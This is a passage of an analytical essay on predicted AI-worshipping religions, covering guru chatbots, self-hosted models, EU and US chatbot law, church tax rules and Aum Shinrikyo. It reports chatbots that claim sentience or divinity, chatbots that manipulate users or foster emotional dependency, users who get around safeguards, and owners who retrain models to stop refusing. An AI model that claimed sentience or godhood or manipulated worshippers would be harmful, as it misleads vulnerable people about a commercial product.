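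The Architect ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT, where anyone could use it for free. In the WIRED article *Spiritual Influencers Say ‘Sentient’ AI Can Help You Solve Life’s Mysteries*, Wright (2025) reported that Grant also planned to offer it on his own messaging platform, partly to avoid future trouble with OpenAI. He would sell subscriptions there to "different levels of mirror recursion". Anyone could message such a chatbot, as McArthur said, but Grant's followers learned from Grant that The Architect was worth messaging, and the paid levels would have given some of them more access than others.

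Pollak calls such products "spiralware", and thinks they appear once businesses notice how much meaning people find in AI. Many of these products serve older faiths. The Indian guru known as Sadhguru has an app that answers questions from a database of his teachings, and Deepak Chopra, a self-help guru in California, has a platform called "Digital Deepak". Dazed's *Can AI gurus answer our most burning spiritual questions?* (2026) describes fake monks and a glamorous Jesus as digital influencers that profit from people's search for meaning. Money isn't always the motive. Fortune's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming spiritual advisers for millions, data shows* (2026) introduces GitaGPT as a business, but Sahu told the Associated Press that it is free and that he has a full-time job building websites.

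Keen (2026), in *An AI Communion of Saints*, discusses Sam Kestenbaum's reporting for Harper's on Americans who say they reach spirits through ChatGPT. Kestenbaum's subjects regard the chatbot as a faster Ouija board and don't think it is alive. One man in Mississippi says he was hearing from a spirit called Verya for years before ChatGPT existed, and she now has her own Reddit board. A person who knew the spirit first can claim an authority that newcomers lack.

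Even Way of the Future, which worships AI, had a human founder, Levandowski. Epstein notes in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that Levandowski filed the paperwork to register it as a church with the US tax authorities.

In *The Guru in Your Pocket*, Shipley (2026) explains how AI itself can act as a charismatic leader. The sociologist Max Weber used the term "charismatic authority" for power that comes from followers' belief in a leader's exceptional qualities. A human leader usually gathers a group that recognises those qualities together, whereas an AI wins people over one at a time because it answers at once, recalls what they have told it and adapts to their circumstances. It might tell someone what their suffering means, even though no answer is objectively correct.

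This fits McArthur's picture of a religion without clergy, but it makes his worry about ownership more serious, because a company can edit or sell an AI's charisma as part of a product, while a human guru's charisma belongs to the guru. Shipley's example of GitaGPT is less convincing. Shipley thinks its authority comes from its personal replies and not from a sacred text, yet Sahu says he trusts it because it draws on the word of God.

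McArthur may still be right that no class of priests will arise, since a few founders and influencers don't amount to one. But his reason, that nobody can claim special access, already looks wrong.

### Downloadable models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone with a suitable computer can run a private copy. The developer can't change or withdraw that copy or read what a believer types into it, and the copy would keep working if the developer went bankrupt. Running one would protect its owner from much of what McArthur feared, although the police could still seize the computer.

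Believers who ran their own model would still be subject to other people's influence. The developer has already shaped the model through training, and others can alter it and publish their version. RAND researchers who analysed 43 cases of AI-related delusion warned that attackers might poison training data to exploit such beliefs. Large models also need expensive hardware and some skill to run, so a congregation would probably rely on one member to maintain the machine. That person could read everyone's prayers and edit the god's instructions without oversight from an attorney general.

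Believers would also lose some protection with a private copy, because a developer can't monitor it for talk of suicide or send it a safer update, and its owner can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. McArthur predicted in 2024 that some companies would always offer chatbots without safeguards, and thought many users would prefer them because they want spontaneity. A private copy might suit a stable believer in a country that persecutes minorities, but it would be a bad choice for someone like the user who died while messaging a chatbot, although the company's safeguards didn't save that user either.

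## How does McArthur think society should respond, and is he right?

McArthur wants companies and governments to manage the dangers of AI worship without trying to prevent it. He thinks societies should be "very aggressive" in making AI companies restrict openly dangerous doctrines and protect users' privacy. In The Conversation he also calls for regulation to stop companies from deliberately exploiting users and to stop chatbots from telling worshippers to commit violence. He supports educating the public about what AI is, how it works and what it can't do. He doesn't expect education to prevent new religions, but he hopes it will keep dangerous misinformation out of them.

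He opposes going further. He thinks companies shouldn't disable a function merely because a religion might develop from it, and governments shouldn't make them do so. This rule would allow a ban on AI telling people that God wants their neighbours dead, but not a ban on AI answering questions about God.

The rule is harder to apply to features that inspire devotion and also do harm. One example is a chatbot's claim to be sentient, which was almost universal in the logs Moore's team studied. A company that removed such claims to protect vulnerable users would also remove much of what McArthur calls apparent consciousness. His wording seems to allow this, since the company's reason is safety, but the removal might prevent more religions than a ban on theology would.

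### Can regulation work?

McArthur doubts that any country or international body can regulate these religions effectively. Users find ways around safeguards, and companies in many countries will soon offer chatbots. If one country restricts chatbots, a company can move to another, so people who want metaphysical answers will always find a chatbot that provides them.

These are good reasons to think that regulation can't eliminate the risk, but it could still reduce it. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, so a company can't avoid it by moving abroad if it wants European customers. A few popular products, especially GPT-4o, also account for much of the known harm. Regulating those products wouldn't stop a determined believer from downloading an unrestricted model, but it could protect someone who only wanted help with work and would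 otherwise end up believing he is a prophet.

By 2024 McArthur sounded more hopeful about government. On the University of Manitoba podcast, he said that leaving AI to companies racing ahead could have very unpredictable results, and that governments with the power to regulate would give people more control. He said that companies seek profit, and that the public's job is to make sure they serve the public good.

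He also attached two conditions to his principle that adults may live as they like. Their consent has to be informed, which includes knowing whether a chatbot is manipulating them, and society has to remember that many users are very young. He thought schools should already be teaching children about relationships with chatbots, and pointed out that Snapchat pins its chatbot above users' conversations with their friends. He was discussing companion chatbots, but both conditions apply equally well to AI that people worship.

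### What the law already covers

EU law goes further than McArthur did on manipulation. The AI Act has banned harmful manipulation since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The ban applies when an AI system's subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

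McArthur wanted to stop deliberate exploitation, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the ban on manipulation can apply even if nobody intended it. A model may learn to manipulate from its training text, or because people rewarded manipulation during training. The examples include a chatbot that incites violence against minorities and a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicide. The ban doesn't cover incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions.

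A chatbot that told its worshippers to attack a critic or give away their savings could plausibly fall under this ban. One that recommended the company's headphones probably wouldn't, because buying headphones does no significant harm. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerable people covers only vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, not devotion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the manipulation ban can cover other vulnerabilities, but that its conditions set a high threshold. A year after the bans took effect, the Forum reported in another post in that series that no authority had announced any enforcement.

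EU privacy law is close to what McArthur asked for. The General Data Protection Regulation, in *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits processing data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs, with some exceptions. The word "philosophical" may extend this protection to people who treat a chatbot as a source of truth but wouldn't call this a religion. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the article also covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, so a record of someone praying to a chatbot would probably be covered.

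But the prohibition doesn't apply when a person explicitly consents, and McArthur expected believers to hand over their data without hesitation. Religious non-profits may also process data about their own members if they have safeguards and don't disclose the data outside the organization without consent. A company that set up its own church might try to use this exception.

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compared laws from 12 states, three already in effect and the rest due to follow in 2027. All 12 require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. In New York, a companion chatbot must tell users that they aren't talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that (Public.law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). These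 disclosures won't do much for someone who worships a chatbot precisely because it isn't human.

The rules on suicide are more useful. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. All 12 states have a similar requirement, and several extend it to other dangers, such as violence towards others. California also lets injured people sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

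States go much further for children. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that California will limit the time minors can spend with chatbots and require companies to alert parents to threats of self-harm. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, explains that a New York law taking effect on 1 January 2027 stops companion chatbots from suggesting to under-18s that they are real people with emotions, opinions or a relationship with the child. The law also bans flattery and encouraging secrecy. New York is therefore banning, for children, much of what McArthur thought would draw people into AI worship.

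McArthur could accept that law, since it is meant to protect children and he makes an exception for the young. But Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several of its categories are broad or undefined. For example, it isn't clear whether a chatbot that tells a 16-year-old what it believes about God is posing as a person with opinions. Penalties can include shutting the chatbot down, which a believer might see as a court destroying a god.

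### Equal legal status

McArthur argues that the law has no basis for distinguishing between religions that worship an AI and those that worship a person or an abstract deity. He says liberal democracies are generally neutral about a religion's origins and teachings. They act against calls for violence or sedition without suppressing the religion itself. He isn't worried that the number of new faiths will overwhelm the authorities, because by his count the United States already has more than 2,500 religions.

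As a guide, he recommends two questions that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) asks about churches applying for tax exemption: whether members truly and sincerely hold their beliefs, and whether their practices are free of anything illegal or contrary to clearly defined public policy.

The best-known American case on sincerity is United States v. Ballard, which the Supreme Court decided in 1944. Guy Ballard had founded the "I AM" movement and claimed to be a divine messenger who could heal the sick. After he died, prosecutors charged his wife and son with mail fraud, alleging that they had raised money on religious claims they knew to be false. The trial judge told the jury to ignore whether the claims were true and decide only whether the defendants honestly believed them. The jury convicted, but an appeals court thought the jury should have considered the truth of the claims as well.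 The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four, because the Constitution doesn't allow a jury to rule on the truth of a religious doctrine.

The Supreme Court didn't decide whether the jury could consider sincerity, though later courts have treated sincerity as a legitimate question. Justice Robert Jackson dissented and would have dismissed the case. He didn't see how jurors could judge whether people believed something without weighing how believable it was.

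Suppose that an AI company founded a church to worship its own chatbot. No American court could ask whether the chatbot was divine, but a court could ask whether the executives believed it was, and an email describing the church as a customer-retention strategy would be evidence that they didn't. Executives who sincerely believed would pass that test. But if the chatbot tells users that it is a god, and nobody at the company told it to, there is no speaker whose honesty a jury can examine, as there was with the Ballards.

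The church could probably pass the other test too, because selling subscriptions to worshippers is legal. It is hard to show that an organization violates public policy. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the withdrawal of Bob Jones University's tax exemption on public policy grounds, but the university had racially discriminatory rules, including a ban on interracial dating.

So a sincere and law-abiding church could meet both of McArthur's criteria while passing its members' money to the company. A tax rule he doesn't mention would be a bigger obstacle. An American charity can't distribute its earnings to insiders or operate for the benefit of private interests, including its founder's. In 1979 the US Tax Court refused an exemption to est of Hawaii, a non-profit that ran self-improvement seminars under licence from for-profit companies, because it served those companies' commercial purposes.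 In 1987 an appeals court upheld a decision to strip the Church of Scientology of California of its exemption because some of its earnings had gone to the founder, L. Ron Hubbard.

A church that paid a company for access to its god would look a lot like est of Hawaii. But if the church lost its tax exemption, it would only have to pay tax, and the company could still run the religion as a business. This rule therefore protects taxpayers more than believers.

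The loose online faiths that McArthur expected might have trouble qualifying as churches. The IRS looks for features such as ordained ministers, established places of worship and regular congregations, though no single feature is decisive. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the Foundation of Human Understanding, which spread its teachings largely by radio and internet, wasn't a church, because hearing the same message at the same time didn't mean its listeners were worshipping together. The group could still be a tax-exempt religious organisation. Followers who met online for regular services would have a better case than people who each worship alone with a chatbot and so have no congregation.

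### Way of the Future

The US authorities had already given one AI church, Way of the Future, the tolerance McArthur was asking for, though he doesn't mention it. The church's founder, Anthony Levandowski, told the IRS that it would promote the worship of a "Godhead" based on AI, and the IRS granted it tax-exempt status in 2017.

Levandowski closed the church himself at the end of 2020 and gave its remaining funds, $175,172, to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil-rights organisation. He announced its revival in 2023. The case shows that worshipping AI doesn't automatically disqualify a church, but it was an easy case because the god was a future AI, which nobody could obey or pay a company to access.

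### Tolerance, equality and celebration

McArthur says that societies should not suppress AI-based religions, that the law should treat them like any other religion, and that people should celebrate them. These three claims need different arguments.

McArthur's practical arguments support only tolerance. If bans don't work, or if they drive believers underground and make them more extreme, governments have a reason not to ban even a religion that everyone finds contemptible. He adds that members of an accepted religion will keep talking to outsiders, who can notice extremism and try to temper it.

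McArthur makes a strong case for equality based on legal neutrality. Believers don't lose their rights because their god is new or because a company made it. But equality gives them only limited protection. The US Constitution's guarantee of religious freedom restrains the government, so it wouldn't stop a company from retiring a chatbot that people worship. The Supreme Court also held in 1990 that the Constitution generally allows neutral laws to apply to religious conduct. In 1993 it struck down a Florida city's rules on animal sacrifice because they targeted followers of Santería. On this reasoning, a safety rule for all chatbots would have a much better chance in court than a rule aimed at AI worship, which is close to the distinction McArthur wanted.

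Celebrating these religions requires evidence that they do good. McArthur expects them to offer comfort and community and to inspire art, music and poetry. In The Conversation he says that they could make the world "a better, richer place" at a time when many older faiths are losing relevance. Some of this will probably happen, but the decline of older faiths shows at most that people may want a replacement, not that a chatbot would be a good one.

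A theological critic could also object that McArthur never criticises the kind of deity AI would be. A being with every trait on his list would still be very different from the loving and incarnate God of Christianity. This objection fails against equal rights, because a neutral state doesn't have to approve of a god to protect its worshippers. It has more force against celebrating AI religions, because McArthur asks people to "value their beliefs", and nobody can sensibly value a belief without looking at what it is. A secular critic could similarly object to a god that flatters its followers and belongs to a company.

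McArthur's own condition of informed consent also makes some AI religions harder to celebrate. If he is right that chatbots only appear conscious, someone who worships one because it says it is alive has been misled about a commercial product, even if the worship is sincere. This doesn't apply to people who revere AI in general, or who find wisdom in a chatbot's words without thinking it has a mind. McArthur could celebrate their faiths more consistently than the ones he mainly predicts.

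### Would most believers be peaceful?

McArthur expects most AI worshippers to be peaceful because most religious believers are. But he compares the new religions with QAnon when he predicts how large and loosely organised they will be. He admits that QAnon is "hardly comforting" as a precedent for extremism, and bases his optimism on established faiths instead.

The two comparisons are hard to reconcile, because PRRI's test for a QAnon believer included agreeing that patriots may have to resort to violence. Most people who agree with that will never hurt anyone, but they are an odd basis for predicting that the new religions will be peaceful. Established faiths also have clergy, schools and long traditions of argument that can restrain dangerous believers. By McArthur's account, the new religions will mostly lack these.

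He is probably still right that most believers would be peaceful, since this is true of almost any large group. It was true of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religion whose members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Aum had roughly 10,000 followers in Japan, and most of them knew nothing about the plan. A peaceful majority is a good reason not to punish everyone who shares a faith, but we can infer little from it about how much harm the rest might do.

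### Does suppression cause violence?

McArthur writes that religious violence is "very often the result of attempts at suppression". He cites no research, though some supports him. The sociologists Brian Grim and Roger Finke compared 143 countries in 2007 and found that restrictions on religion by governments and by society were strongly associated with violent religious persecution. The political scientist Nilay Saiya has found that countries that restrict religion tend to have more religious terrorism.

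Grim and Finke measured how many people were physically abused or displaced because of their religion. That is largely violence against believers, whereas McArthur was warning about violence by them. Saiya's work is closer to McArthur's claim, but cause and effect are hard to separate because governments also impose restrictions in response to violence. These studies compare whole countries, so they can't show what would happen if one government restricted one small online sect.

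Aum is a counterexample. The Tokyo authorities registered it as a religious corporation in August 1989, which gave it tax advantages and some protection from official interference. By then, members had already murdered a follower who wanted to leave. That November they killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was helping members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Police found an Aum badge in the family's home but didn't solve the case for years, partly because they were wary of investigating a religion. In June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people.

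Fear of the police did play a part in the subway attack, which killed at least 13 people. Aum's leaders expected police raids and hoped the attack would disrupt them. But by then the group had been killing people for six years while it enjoyed legal protection. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had also told followers that enemies were attacking them with poison gas. McArthur is right that a sense of persecution is dangerous, but a group can develop one without being suppressed, particularly if its source of revealed truth keeps confirming it.

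After the attack, a court dissolved Aum's religious corporation, so the group lost its legal privileges. In 1997 a government commission refused to ban the group itself. Aum's successors still operate in Japan, and the authorities have kept them under surveillance since 2000.
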